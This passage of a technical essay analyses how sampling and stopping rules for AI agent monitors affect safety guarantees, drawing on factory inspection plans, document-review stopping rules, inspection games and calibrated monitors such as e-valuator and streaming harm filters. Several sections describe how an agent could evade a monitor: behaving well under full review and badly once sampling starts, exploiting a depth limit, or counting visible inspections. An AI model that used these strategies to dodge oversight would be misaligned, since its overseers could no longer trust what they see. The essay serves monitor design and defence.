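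### Dodge's continuous sampling plan

Factories faced a version of this problem long before AI developers did. In 1943 Harold Dodge published a plan for inspecting goods as they come off a production line. *GERT Analysis of Dodge's CSP-1 Continuous Sampling Plan* (Shankar and Mohapatra, 1994) restates the procedure. The inspector starts by checking every unit. After i units in a row without a defect, the inspector checks only a random fraction f of the units. If one of those is defective, the inspector goes back to checking every unit until another i in a row are clean. The inspector corrects or replaces every defective unit found.

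Let p be the chance that a unit is defective, and let q = 1 − p. The inspector then checks on average a share

F = f/(f + (1 − f)qⁱ)

of the units, and the share of defective units after inspection is p(1 − F). This has a maximum, because worse production also triggers more full inspection. One plan in Shankar and Mohapatra's tables has i = 108 and f = 0.102, so the inspector wants 108 clean units in a row and then checks about one in ten. If 0.1% of units are defective, the inspector checks 11% of them. If 2% are, the inspector checks half. Whatever the defect rate, no more than 1% of the units that leave the factory are defective in the long run.

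Dodge proved his limit for production in "statistical control". *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control*, by Derman, Johns and Lieberman, defines this as every item having the same chance of being defective, independently of the others. In *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, Lieberman (1953) proved that the plan still guarantees a limit without this assumption, but the limit is different. *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes* (Hryniewicz, 2011) gives it as (1 − f)/(1 + if). For the plan above, the limit rises from 1% to 7.5%.

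Following a 1965 analysis, Hryniewicz describes the worst case as an omniscient "evil demon" who tries to outsmart the inspector. The demon makes perfect units as long as the inspector checks everything. After 108 of them, the inspector starts checking only a sample, and the demon makes only defective units. About nine get through before the inspector checks one. The demon then goes back to perfect units and the cycle repeats, so about nine units in every 118 are defective, which is the 7.5%.

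Hryniewicz notes that critics find these conditions hardly realistic, and prefers a model in which quality is usually acceptable and then suddenly drops. That seems right for a factory, since a machine tool's output doesn't depend on whether the inspector has started sampling. An agent might be able to tell that sampling has started, for example because its actions no longer wait for a verdict. It could then follow the demon's strategy of behaving well under full review and badly under light review.

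A monitor can also apply the plan to the steps of a single run. With i = 50 and f = 1/4, it would read the first 50 steps of a clean 200-step run and about a quarter of the other 150, or about 88 steps in all. It would catch a single late unsafe step 25% of the time, while a uniform random sample of 88 steps would catch it 44% of the time. The 15-step clearance rule would miss it, because that monitor stops reading for good. Reading the beginning more closely helps only if unsafe steps tend to come early, or if a clean beginning makes later ones less likely.

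Whole trajectories fit the factory model better, since a coding assistant that completes thousands of tasks a day is something like a production line. Reviewers could read every run after a model update, then only a sample after enough clean runs. But Dodge's limit assumes that the inspector replaces bad units, and reviewers who find a deleted database a day later can't replace the bad run. The limit also covers only the average share of defective units. Girshick (1954), in *A Sequential Inspection Plan for Quality Control*, says that an inspector who samples is aiming for "tolerable product" rather than perfect product, but for some agent actions no rate above zero may be tolerable.

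Girshick's own plan, designed for card-punch work at the US Census Bureau, does not assume stable quality. Operators there transferred trade data to punched cards. The inspector divides the work into consecutive segments and checks one random item from each until finding 16 errors. If that took at least 400 checks, the inspector starts counting again. If it took fewer, the inspector fully checks the next stretch of work, which is longer the sooner the errors came. With segments of 20 items, the average share of errors left in the work cannot exceed 3.8%, whether or not quality is stable. The plan never ends inspection because quality looks good, and Girshick considered it desirable that checking acceptable work could go on indefinitely. He also warned that the guarantee holds only in the long run, which "may be very long indeed" when segments are large.

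Some later variations on Dodge's plan suit agents better than the original. Derman and colleagues proposed one in which an inspector who finds a defective item also checks the rest of its segment. An agent monitor can easily do the same, because the steps it skipped are still in the log. Girshick adds that human reviewers usually become careless when they have to check 100% of a large volume. Reading everything is therefore not always as safe as it appears.

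### Stopping rules for document review

Lawyers who search company files for evidence and scientists who screen thousands of abstracts for a literature review have also studied when to stop reading. In both fields, software ranks the documents by how relevant they seem, people read from the top, and the software updates the ranking as they go. The usual target is recall, the share of all relevant documents that the reviewers have found. Reviewers must decide when to stop without knowing how many relevant documents remain.

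A popular rule when screening documents is to stop after a fixed number of irrelevant ones in a row, which closely resembles clearing an agent after a clean stretch of steps. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen (2020) point out in *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews* that a long irrelevant stretch suggests that only a small proportion of the unread documents are relevant, but that can still be a lot of documents if many are unread.

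Their alternative uses the sampling formula in reverse. At some point the reviewers stop following the ranking and draw unread documents at random. They calculate the smallest number of relevant documents that would have to remain for recall to be below the target. Then they calculate the probability that the sample would contain as few relevant documents as it did if that many remained. They stop reviewing if this probability is below 5%.

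Callaghan and Müller-Hansen tested this on 21 collections from completed reviews, 100 times each, aiming for 95% recall with 95% confidence. The random-sampling rule missed the target in 3.3% of runs and saved 15% of the reading on average. A variant that treats the most recently ranked documents as if they were a random sample missed it in 1% and saved 17%. Stopping after 50 irrelevant documents in a row saved 41% but missed the target in 39% of runs.

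So the reliable rules saved rather little effort. In one collection, only 47 of 5,999 documents were relevant. The reviewers met the target once they had found 45 of them, with 5,029 documents still unread. To justify stopping, they had to rule out that three or more of the unread documents were relevant. By the same formula, that requires reading about 3,200 of them at random and finding none that are relevant. To rule out even one unsafe step among the unread steps with 95% confidence, a monitor has to read 95% of them. These rules save effort when there are many things to find and missing a few is acceptable, but neither is usually true of an agent's run.

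Another problem with the more successful variant is that it is safe only if the documents already read are at least as likely to be relevant as the unread ones. That is a reasonable assumption when software has put the most likely documents first. But a monitor that follows an agent reads steps in the order they happen, and there is no reason to expect the early ones to be the most suspicious.

*Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) describes how sampling to a foregone conclusion occurs in document review, when reviewers keep estimating recall and stop the first time the estimate looks high enough. In the paper's simplest example, reviewers aim for 50% recall and estimate it from a random sample of ten relevant documents. By the paper's formula, they stop at an average recall of only about 45%. Another common practice, "accept on zero", fails for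 the same reason. Reviewers sample the unread documents, stop if the sample contains nothing relevant, and otherwise continue and try again later.

The same can happen with the 300 clean trajectories. If 1% of runs are unsafe, a sample of 300 contains no unsafe runs about 5% of the time. A deployer who draws a new sample every week and relaxes monitoring after the first clean one has about a 40% chance of relaxing it within ten weeks, even if the unsafe rate stays at 1%.

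Lewis and colleagues solve this by fixing the stopping point in advance. Before the main review, someone labels a random sample and notes which documents in it are relevant. The main review stops once it has found a set number of these. For 80% recall with 95% confidence, it must find 14 out of 14, 28 out of 30 or 135 out of 158. In the first case, a review that had not yet reached 80% of the relevant documents would have found all 14 with a probability of at most 0.8¹⁴, or 4.4%. The smallest sample rarely requires the least work, because finding the last of the 14 documents can take a long time. In one of their test categories, the longest review with 14 documents took 14 times as much work as the longest with 30.

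This method could work for an archive of finished trajectories that a classifier has ranked by suspicion, but it needs a random sample containing at least 14 unsafe runs. If one run in 1,000 is unsafe, someone has to read about 14,000 trajectories in full before the main review can begin. The guarantee also covers only a share of the unsafe runs, so up to a fifth may remain unread, and these are the ones the classifier ranked least suspicious.

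The theory has had a limited effect on practice, even in its own field. *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* looked at 96 literature reviews in which software had excluded documents that nobody read, and 57 of the reviews did not state their stopping rule.

### When conduct may depend on the rule

The comparison so far assumes that where unsafe steps occur doesn't depend on which steps the monitor reads, and that may be wrong. An agent could learn that the monitor doesn't read past step 50, or an attacker could plant an instruction that takes effect after that point. This can also happen without anyone intending it. If developers correct only the misbehaviour that a monitor reports during training, the remaining misbehaviour will tend to be in steps the monitor doesn't read.

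If a rule reads at most 50 of 200 steps, its probabilities of reading each step add up to at most 50, so at least one of them is 25% or lower. No such rule can therefore guarantee more than a 25% chance of reading a single unsafe step, wherever it falls. Sampling 50 steps uniformly at random achieves that guarantee, since every step has exactly a 25% chance of being read. A depth limit that reads only the first 50 steps has the same average chance over all positions, but no chance of reading an unsafe step among the last 150.

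This argument assumes nothing about what an agent wants. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Neoh and colleagues, 2026) takes a similarly broad view. It treats AI oversight as a game between defenders and attackers, and counts worst-case failures as attackers.

Inspection games add incentives to the theory by modeling an inspector with limited resources who faces someone who may gain by breaking the rules. Game theorists developed them for arms control in the 1960s (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002, *Inspection games*). *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) shows that if an undetected violation brings the inspectee a gain of d and a detected one brings a loss of b, the inspectee does better to obey whenever the chance of detection is above d/(b + d). A 25% chance is enough if the gain is less than a third of the loss. After a depth limit,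 the chance of detection is zero, so no penalty is large enough to deter a violation. It is unclear how well this describes a language model, which may not weigh gains and losses this way.

von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, analyses a case that is closer to live monitoring, in which the inspectee can see each inspection as it happens. The smallest version has two steps and one inspection. Suppose a successful violation is worth 1 and a detected one costs 1. If the inspector always checks the first step, the inspectee waits and violates at the second, for a certain gain of 1. The inspector's best plan is to check the first step with probability 1/3 and otherwise save the inspection for the second, which brings the expected gain down to 1/3. If the inspectee could not see the inspections, the inspector could choose either step with equal probability and reduce the gain to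 zero.

Visible inspections put the inspector at a disadvantage when their number is limited, because the inspectee can violate freely for the rest of the game once the last one is used. A monitor with a fixed budget of 50 reads per run has the same weakness if the agent can count them. The monitor can avoid this by deciding independently at each step whether to read it, for example with probability 1/4. The number of reads then varies from run to run, but the chance that the monitor reads the next step is always 1/4.

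Committing to the sampling rate in advance also helps. In von Stengel's model, an inspector who can credibly announce a random schedule does better than one who can't, because the inspectee then obeys as long as inspections remain. Without commitment, inspectors tend to save effort when violations seem rare. Heavier penalties then lead to less inspection, while the rate of violations depends only on what the inspector stands to gain or lose, a known paradox that *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* points out. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) studies an overseer who commits to an audit strategy before the agents respond. The deployer can publish the rate as long as it keeps the choice of steps secret.

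Keeping the sample secret can be difficult in practice. Avenhaus found that ticket checks on Munich's public transport were about as frequent as his theory recommends, yet the fines brought in only half of what the inspectors cost. One reason, he says, is that regular fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before they could check anyone. An agent gets a similar warning if it has to wait half a minute whenever a monitor reads one of its steps. If the monitor reads the steps after the run, the deployer can draw the sample once the agent has finished and can no longer react. For live review, the deployer would have to hide when the monitor is reading, either by delaying every step equally or by letting the agent continue in the meantime. In the second case, the alarm may come too late to stop the action.

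## Experiments with statistically calibrated stopping thresholds

The calculations for Wald's test and CUSUM assumed that the deployer knows how often the monitor flags safe and unsafe steps. In practice nobody knows this in advance, but the deployer may have a calibration set, a collection of past runs labelled safe or unsafe. Two recent methods, e-valuator and a simpler rival, use such a set to choose an alarm threshold with a guarantee for future runs. Both stop early only to raise an alarm, and otherwise the monitor reads to the end.

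### How e-valuator sets its threshold

Sadhuka and colleagues built e-valuator as a wrapper for any verifier, a model that scores a run after each step. In their experiments, a run is successful if its final answer is correct, and a false alarm is an alarm on a successful run.

The method splits the calibration runs into two halves. It uses the first half to learn how the scores of successful and unsuccessful runs differ, which it expresses as a density ratio:

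Mₜ = p₀(s₁, …, sₜ)/p₁(s₁, …, sₜ).

Here s₁, …, sₜ are the scores up to step t, p₀ is the probability density of that sequence among unsuccessful runs, and p₁ is its density among successful ones. This is Wald's likelihood ratio for the whole sequence, so the scores don't have to be independent.

Estimating either density directly would be hard, because a long sequence of scores can take so many forms. Bayes' rule gives an easier route:

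Mₜ = P(failure | scores so far)/P(success | scores so far) × P(success)/P(failure).

The first fraction needs only a classifier that predicts failure from the scores so far. Sadhuka and colleagues train a separate logistic regression for each step number. Suppose the predicted chance of failure after step 3 is 80%. If half of all runs fail, M₃ is 0.8/0.2 × 0.5/0.5 = 4. If only one run in ten fails, M₃ is 0.8/0.2 × 0.9/0.1 = 36, because 80% is much further from the average failure rate of 10%.

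If the ratio were exact, Ville's inequality would justify raising an alarm when M reaches 1/α, without more data. That guarantee doesn't hold for an estimated ratio, so e-valuator sets its threshold using the second half of the calibration runs. It records the highest value of M in each successful run in that half. A new successful run causes a false alarm exactly when its peak exceeds the threshold, so the threshold must be high enough that at most a share α of successful runs peak above it. Using peaks accounts for the monitor checking after every step.

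The calibration runs are only a sample, and an unlucky sample could contain unusually low peaks. The user therefore chooses a second number, δ, which is the accepted risk of ending up with a threshold that is too low. E-valuator sorts the n peaks from lowest to highest and uses the k-th, where k is the smallest number that satisfies

P(Bin(n, 1 − α) ≥ k) ≤ δ,

and Bin(n, 1 − α) is the number of heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability 1 − α. With probability at least 1 − δ, the resulting monitor flags no more than a share α of successful runs.

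The highest finite threshold is the highest peak. There k = n, and the condition becomes (1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ, so the calibration set must contain at least log δ/log(1 − α) successful runs. With α and δ both at 5%, the minimum is 59 runs, since 0.95⁵⁹ is 4.8% and 0.95⁵⁸ is 5.1%. With 58 runs, even the highest peak might be too low, so e-valuator sets the threshold to infinity and never raises an alarm. With 93 runs, it can use the second-highest peak.

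*Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the same formula for a monitor that aborts agents likely to fail. The table gives the minimum for several limits on false alarms. The last column is for a weaker guarantee, which limits the false alarm rate only on average over possible calibration sets.

| Highest acceptable false alarm rate | Safe runs needed for 95% confidence | Safe runs needed for a guarantee on average |
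| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 29 | 9 |
| 5% | 59 | 19 |
| 2% | 149 | 49 |
| 1% | 299 | 99 |

These are the minimum numbers of runs for setting the threshold. E-valuator needs about the same number of additional runs to learn the density ratio, and Sadhuka and colleagues recommend a few hundred labelled runs in total. With 100, the results varied more between calibration sets.

Ruan and colleagues place a check at each of an agent's first six rounds and search 46,656 combinations of settings for the one that saves the most computation. The chosen combination may owe some of its apparent accuracy to luck, so a formal guarantee also requires a set of runs that played no part in the search. All the checks must be tested together on that set. If two checks each let 98% of successful runs through, the pair could let through anything from 96% to 98%, depending on whether they stop the same runs.

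### E-valuator's results

Sadhuka and colleagues tested e-valuator on six datasets, three of mathematics problems (GSM8k, MATH and AIME) and three of questions on general or specialist knowledge (HotpotQA, MedQA and MMLU-Pro). The agents were two tool-calling systems, Aviary and OctoTools, and Claude Sonnet 4 reasoning step by step. The verifiers that scored them were Claude Haiku 3.5 for the tool-calling agents and a model trained to judge reasoning steps for Sonnet. The verifiers were not very good; they scored a successful run above an unsuccessful one between 59% and 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

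The main experiments used 20% of each dataset for calibration and the rest for testing. E-valuator kept false alarms below the chosen limit on all six datasets. The next table shows the HotpotQA results with a limit of 40%.

| Alarm rule | Successful runs flagged | Unsuccessful runs caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |
| Same calibration, applied to the verifier's raw score | 12% | 36% |
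| Estimated density ratio with a variant of Ville's threshold | 41% | 84% |
| Raw score below 0.4 | 60% | 84% |

The last two rules catch more failures but break the limit on false alarms. A fifth rule, which first corrected the verifier's scores to match real success rates (so that, for example, 30% of runs with a score of 0.3 succeed), also broke the limit. Accurate probabilities do not limit the false alarm rate, as Sadhuka and colleagues show with an invented verifier. It gives 99% of runs a score of 0.005 and the other 1% a score of 0.5, and both scores are accurate probabilities of success. An alarm at any score below 0.01 flags half of the successful runs, because the low-scoring runs are so numerous that they produce about as many successes as the high-scoring ones.

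E-valuator also raised its alarms earlier. On MATH with a limit of 30%, it rejected unsuccessful runs after 5.5 steps on average, while the other rules took at least 6.8.

Stopping these runs saves tokens but loses some correct answers. On MATH, Sonnet answered 57% of the problems correctly without a monitor. With e-valuator, it used 84% of the tokens and answered 49% correctly, so it lost about one correct answer in seven. The rules based on the verifier's score alone needed more than 98% of the tokens to reach similar accuracy. On its best dataset, e-valuator kept 90% of the original accuracy with 80% of the tokens.

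Most of the tokens saved are the agent's. The monitor still reads every step of every run it does not flag, and in a safety setting that would be nearly every run. The limits of 30% and 40% are also far too loose for most safety monitoring, since a coding agent that stopped for review in three or four of every ten harmless tasks would exhaust its reviewers.

### A single threshold on the latest score

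Schirmer and colleagues asked whether the density ratio is necessary. Their monitor raises an alarm at the first score below a fixed threshold, as in the online-shop example. They choose the threshold in one of two ways.

The first is conformal risk control, which provides the weaker guarantee in the sample-size table. If a candidate threshold flags k of the n safe calibration runs, the method adds one hypothetical safe run that is also flagged, giving a rate of (k + 1)/(n + 1). It picks the highest threshold that keeps this rate within the limit. With 59 safe runs and a limit of 5%, the threshold can flag at most two of them.

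The second method calculates an upper confidence bound on the true rate of false alarms and picks the highest threshold that keeps this bound within the limit. With 59 safe runs and 95% confidence, the threshold must not flag any of those runs.

The difference matters most when the calibration set is small. With 19 safe runs and a limit of 5%, conformal risk control allows no false alarms in the calibration set, and the expected rate on new runs is then 5%. But the actual rate depends on which 19 runs the deployer collected. It exceeds 5% for about 38% of possible calibration sets and 10% for about 14%. Because a deployer calibrates once and keeps the resulting threshold, the second method is safer if enough labelled runs exist.

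Schirmer and colleagues compared both versions with e-valuator, giving every monitor the same scores. On MATH, the task was to catch wrong solutions by Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of the problems, and by Mistral-7B, which solved 26%. The other two datasets concern harm. FineHarm contains single chatbot responses, and the Anthropic red-teaming dataset contains conversations in which people tried to make a chatbot misbehave.

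The paper presents its results as graphs. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, a summary from DeepLearning.AI, gives approximate figures for conformal risk control and e-valuator at a false alarm limit of 20%:

| Dataset | Single threshold: caught | Average point of alarm | E-valuator: caught | Average point of alarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH, Mistral-7B | 80% | 35% of the solution | 80% | 40% |
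| MATH, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 40% of the solution | 76% | 49% |
| FineHarm | 99.5% | 14% of the response | 99.5% | 14% |
| Red teaming | 32% | 26% of the conversation | 54% | 55% |

The red-teaming row shows a large trade-off between catching more conversations and catching them sooner. Its exact figures are uncertain, because they do not appear in the paper's text and the summary wrongly describes FineHarm as multi-turn. The direction of the trade-off is right, though, since Schirmer and colleagues write that e-valuator caught the most red-teaming conversations and the single threshold raised alarms earlier.

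Even if the figures are exact, they don't show that the single threshold would catch any given conversation sooner, because each average leaves out the conversations that the monitor missed. Suppose e-valuator caught the same 32% just as early, plus another 22% at an average of 97% of the way through. Its overall average would then be 55%, as reported, and the single threshold would look faster only because it missed the conversations that e-valuator caught late.

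The two papers' results seem to conflict on how well a single threshold works. Sadhuka and colleagues tested almost the same rule (the second row of the HotpotQA table), and it caught less than half as many failures as e-valuator. The most likely explanation is the quality of the scores. On FineHarm, where the verifier was trained on the same kind of data, one score was enough to detect nearly every harmful response. The verifiers for HotpotQA and the red-teaming conversations were weaker, so there was more to gain from combining scores across steps.

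Score quality also affected the results more than the choice of statistical method did. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced the verifier for Mistral's solutions with the model's own confidence in its words, the share of wrong solutions caught at a 30% limit fell from over 90% to about 50%, whichever monitor they used.

Most of this evidence concerns whether answers are correct. All six of e-valuator's datasets test this, as does MATH in the second paper. FineHarm and the red-teaming conversations test for harm, but they contain chatbot text, with no tool use or long sequences of actions.

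### Limiting misses instead of false alarms

A deployer can instead calibrate the single threshold to limit misses. The calculation is the same, except that it uses unsafe runs and counts those the monitor fails to flag. Schirmer and colleagues then choose the lowest threshold that meets the limit, since a higher one would only add false alarms.

Guaranteeing a miss rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence again takes at least 59 labelled unsafe runs. These are much harder to collect than safe ones. If one run in 1,000 is unsafe, reviewers would have to read about 59,000 random runs to find them. Staging attacks produces unsafe runs faster, but the guarantee then covers only misbehaviour that resembles those attacks.

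The false alarm rate depends on the unsafe runs that are hardest to detect. With exactly 59 unsafe runs, the threshold has to catch them all. If the lowest score in one of them is 0.93, the threshold must be above 0.93, and the monitor will flag every safe run with even one score of 0.93 or less. In tests on MATH, both calibration methods kept misses within the limit, but strict limits led to high false alarm rates, which were higher for Claude than for Mistral. Schirmer and colleagues mention that Claude produces more correct solutions, but this can't explain the difference by itself, because the false alarm rate is measured only on correct solutions. Claude's mistakes may look more like its correct work.

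In *Learn then Bet*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) derive bounds on both false alarms and missed failures for one monitor. They assume that future runs do not differ systematically from past ones and that removing one run from the data would barely change the trained monitor. The monitor combines simple rules about events such as tool errors and repeated actions, and it can intervene from step 50 onwards. They trained it on 180 runs of a coding agent and tested it on 120 others. It stopped 29 of the 98 failing runs and 3 of the 22 successful ones, saving 34% of the tokens. It missed 70% of the failures. The false alarm rate was 13.6%, but with only 22 successful runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 35%. A bound on misses is useful only if it is low, which requires a monitor that separates failing runs from successful ones well.

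### Whether e-valuator can limit misses

The two main papers contradict each other on whether e-valuator can limit missed detections. Sadhuka and colleagues, in the footnote mentioned earlier, suggest swapping the two hypotheses to limit misses. Schirmer and colleagues write that e-valuator can control only false alarms, and that they know of no monitoring tool for language models that guarantees a missed-detection rate.

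Schirmer and colleagues are right that e-valuator, in its standard form, does not limit how many unsuccessful runs it misses, because it sets its threshold using only successful runs.

The swap is valid, but it produces a rule for clearing runs early. 1/M grows as a run looks safer, and the monitor clears the run when 1/M exceeds a threshold set from the peaks of 1/M in unsafe calibration runs.

This version is slow to clear new runs when unsafe behavior starts late in a calibration run. Suppose that one of the 59 unsafe calibration runs behaves well for 149 steps and then deletes a database. Its value of 1/M may keep rising until step 149, and the threshold can't be lower than that peak. A new run must then look safer than this one did just before the deletion, so the monitor may have to read about 150 clean steps before it can clear any run.

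The deployer could also keep e-valuator as an alarm, record the peak of M in each of 59 unsafe runs, and set the threshold just below the lowest peak. With 95% confidence, the monitor would then miss at most 5% of unsafe runs, although it may raise many false alarms. This applies Schirmer and colleagues' own method to M instead of the raw score, so their statement is too strong if it means that e-valuator could never limit misses. Neither paper tests either version.

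### What a depth limit does to the guarantee

All these guarantees assume that the monitor keeps reading until it raises an alarm or the run ends. Suppose the deployer adds a depth limit of d steps to save computation. Let L be the share of unsafe runs that first become unsafe after step d.

If the monitor raises alarms only in response to unsafe steps it has read, it can't catch any of these runs. Its missed-detection rate is therefore at least L, no matter how good the verifier is or how many calibration runs the deployer has. For example, if 20% of unsafe runs turn unsafe after the limit, the monitor misses at least 20% of all unsafe runs.

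A real monitor also raises some alarms by mistake, and a few of these will happen to stop a run that would have turned unsafe later. Let f be the share of late-onset runs that the monitor flags within the first d steps, and let m be its missed-detection rate for unsafe runs with earlier onset. The overall missed-detection rate is then

L(1 − f) + (1 − L)m,

which is at least L(1 − f). If late-onset runs look just like safe ones until they turn, f is also the share of safe runs that the monitor flags. To keep misses within a limit ε that is smaller than L, it must flag at least 1 − ε/L of safe runs.

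| Unsafe runs with onset after the depth limit | Minimum misses if the monitor flags 5% of safe runs | Safe runs it must flag to keep misses to 5% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 4.75% | None |
| 10% | 9.5% | At least 50% |
| 20% | 19% | At least 75% |
| 50% | 47.5% | At least 90% |

A guarantee on false alarms doesn't limit how many unsafe runs a monitor misses by stopping early. Reading fewer steps can only remove false alarms, so a monitor calibrated on complete runs to flag at most 5% of safe ones still meets that limit when it stops at step 20. A deployer who tracks only the false alarm rate would see it improve.

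A guarantee on misses fails if the deployer calibrates on complete runs and adds the depth limit afterwards. If the limit is in place during calibration, the guarantee holds, but the threshold may have to rise until the monitor flags most safe runs. This makes the problem visible, provided the calibration set contains a realistic number of late-onset runs. If all staged attacks begin within the first few steps, L is zero in the calibration set and the depth limit looks harmless.

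### When the agent or its tasks change

The guarantees also assume that future runs come from the same distribution as the calibration runs. A model update, a new tool or a different kind of task can violate this assumption.

Longer tasks can raise the false alarm rate above its calibrated level even if neither the agent nor the monitor gets worse. Suppose a deployer calibrates on 50-step runs, 5% of which trigger a false alarm, and the agent then moves on to 200-step tasks. If each 50-step stretch carries the same independent risk, the false alarm rate rises to 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5%.

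Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, found a similar increase for monitors that read an agent's internal activations. One test used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which tool results contain planted malicious instructions. Gao calibrated on 100 cases with safe attempts and set thresholds for a false alarm rate of at most 10%. On new user tasks from the same benchmark, with the same agent, the main monitors had false alarm rates of 18.7% to 20%. If the new cases had come from the same distribution as the calibration cases, the probability of a rate of at least 18.7% would have been only about 0.2%.

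In the same study, a good average score did not guarantee detection. One secondary monitor scored unsafe attempts above safe ones 92% of the time, yet at the threshold for 5% false alarms it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. In another test, on agents operating a website, Gao had only 23 independent safe units for calibration, fewer than the 29 needed for a 10% limit, so the procedure set no threshold and the monitor raised no alarms. Gao does not count the resulting false alarm rate of zero as a success.

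*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) applies conformal risk control to agents' tool calls and finds the same weakness. It calibrates on three of AgentDojo's four sets of tools and tests on the fourth, with a 2% limit on violations. Ordinary conformal risk control met the limit in 12 of 24 combinations of model and tool set, and a version with separate thresholds for different roles met it in 19. In another test, the attacks no longer repeated the attacker's exact text. A threshold calibrated on the old attacks then gave violation rates of 4.8% on average and 60% in the worst case. Recalibrating reduced the rate to 0.06% or less.

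Recalibration therefore works, but it needs new labelled runs each time. Ruan and colleagues say that after such a change the deployer must refresh the classifier, its thresholds and the overall guarantee. This is manageable for false alarms, because safe runs are plentiful and reviewers soon notice when too many alarms are mistaken. Misses are harder, because the deployer needs unsafe runs by the new agent, and reviewers may not notice a rise in misses since missed runs raise no alarms.

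## Experiments on text as it is generated

A chatbot usually displays its answer as it writes, so a filter that waits for the complete text either keeps the user waiting or reacts after the harmful part is already on the screen. Several groups have built monitors that follow the text as it appears and cut it off if it becomes harmful. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) introduced one such model, the streaming content monitor, along with FineHarm, the dataset on which a single calibrated threshold caught nearly every harmful response.

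### Training a monitor on unfinished text

FineHarm has about 29,000 prompts with one response each, and 12,837 of the responses are harmful. To train a monitor that works on unfinished text, Li and colleagues needed to know which words were harmful. They tried comparing each word's probability under a safety-trained model and an uncensored version of it, and asking GPT-4o-mini to make responses harmless by deleting words. When they checked the results by hand, neither method had given sensible labels.

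They settled on a cruder rule, in which a language model marks each sentence as harmful or harmless, and all the content words in a harmful sentence, such as its nouns, verbs and adjectives, count as harmful. If a burglary guide contains the sentence "Force the kitchen window with a screwdriver", then "kitchen" gets the same label as "force". The labels therefore locate harmful sentences fairly well but give little information about which words make them harmful. By this rule, 46% of the sentences and 33% of the words in a typical harmful response are harmful.

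The monitor learns two tasks at once. It scores each token using only the prompt and the text so far, and it scores the whole response at the last token. A third part of the training objective ties the two together. If h is the score for the whole response and c is the highest score of any token, the penalty is

−ln(1 − h + hc).

With h at 0.9, the penalty is 1.66 if the highest token score is 0.1, but only 0.09 if that score is 0.9. A response that the model considers harmful as a whole must therefore contain at least one token that it considers harmful. Without this penalty, the largest version of the monitor missed 7.6% of harmful responses instead of 2.8%, but flagged 0.7% of safe ones instead of 2.3%.

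After training, Li and colleagues remove the whole-response scorer and stop a response once k tokens have scored above a threshold. The tokens need not be consecutive, and the count never goes down. The main results use k = 4.

The next table compares the largest monitor, which has 7 billion parameters, with a model of the same size trained only to judge complete responses.

| Monitor | Harmful responses missed | Safe responses flagged |
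| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on complete responses, reads the complete response | 7.7% | 6.7% |
| Trained on complete responses, judges the text as it grows | 1.6% | 36.8% |
| Streaming content monitor | 2.8% | 2.3% |

The middle row shows an ordinary filter run on unfinished text. It flagged more than a third of the safe responses, even though Li and colleagues chose its threshold and its k to suit the task. The streaming content monitor avoids flagging so many safe responses, and all three of its sizes reached a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for harmful and safe responses) above 0.95. It doesn't always beat a model that reads complete responses, which did slightly better at 1.5 billion parameters.

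Raising k reduces false alarms but increases misses. As k grows, precision (the share of flagged responses that are harmful) rises from about 0.84 to 0.98, while recall (the share of harmful responses flagged) falls from about 0.99 to 0.91. Precision depends on the share of harmful responses in the test set, here 44%. At that share, these figures correspond to a false alarm rate that falls from about 15% to 1.5% and a missed-detection rate that rises from about 1% to 9%.

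### What "18% of tokens" means

The streaming content monitor caught about half of the harmful responses within the first 10% of their tokens and over 80% within the first 30%. On average, it stopped the harmful responses it caught after 18% of their tokens. The abstract's phrase "only seeing the first 18% of tokens in responses on average" could be misread as covering all responses. The monitor reads any response it doesn't flag to the end, which should include every safe one.

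Suppose a chatbot writes a million responses of 400 words each, and 1% of them are harmful. If the monitor catches 97% of the harmful ones and stops reading them after 72 words on average, it skips about 328 words in each of 9,700 responses. That is about 3.2 million of the 400 million words, or 0.8%. In FineHarm, harmful responses are nearly twice as long as safe ones (416 words against 216). With those lengths, the monitor would skip about 1.5% of the words.

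The effect on users is much larger. With the monitor, they would see about 820,000 of the 4 million words in the harmful responses, a reduction of 80%. Some of those 820,000 words come before anything harmful, so the reduction in harmful text may be greater.

False alarms are a bigger problem at this scale than the table suggests, because a monitor that performs well on a balanced test set can still interrupt mostly harmless text when harm is rare. If the monitor flags 2.3% of the 990,000 safe responses, it cuts off about 22,600 of them, and seven in ten interrupted responses would be safe. It may raise fewer false alarms on ordinary traffic, because 37% of the safe responses in FineHarm answer harmful prompts.

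### Different rules for raising the alarm

Stopping a response once k tokens have been marked harmful causes more false alarms on longer texts. Suppose a monitor wrongly marks one safe token in 1,000, and its errors are independent. A safe response of 500 tokens then has a 0.2% chance of getting at least four marks, but one of 5,000 tokens has a 73% chance. A value of k that works for short responses could therefore stop most long ones that are safe.

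Qwen3Guard-Stream, a monitor from Alibaba, instead requires two unsafe tokens in a row. Under the same assumptions, the chance of a false alarm in 5,000 tokens is about 0.5%. The actual advantage is probably smaller because real errors tend to cluster. For example, a safe passage about explosives can mislead a monitor for several tokens.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) also describes a more careful way to find the onset. Several language models write continuations for each prefix of an unsafe response. If at least 85% of these are unsafe or controversial, the prefix becomes a candidate. Another model then judges the prefix alone, because a harmless beginning may still be given a harmful continuation. The onset is the first token at which both tests flag the prefix.

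To check the timing of alarms, human annotators marked the first unsafe sentence in each response. On 813 ordinary responses, the monitor's first flagged token fell inside the marked sentence 86% of the time. On 569 responses that included the model's written reasoning, the monitor detected the unsafe content within 128 tokens in about 67% of cases. The Qwen team removed responses on which annotators disagreed, so these tests leave out the cases where the onset is hardest to locate.

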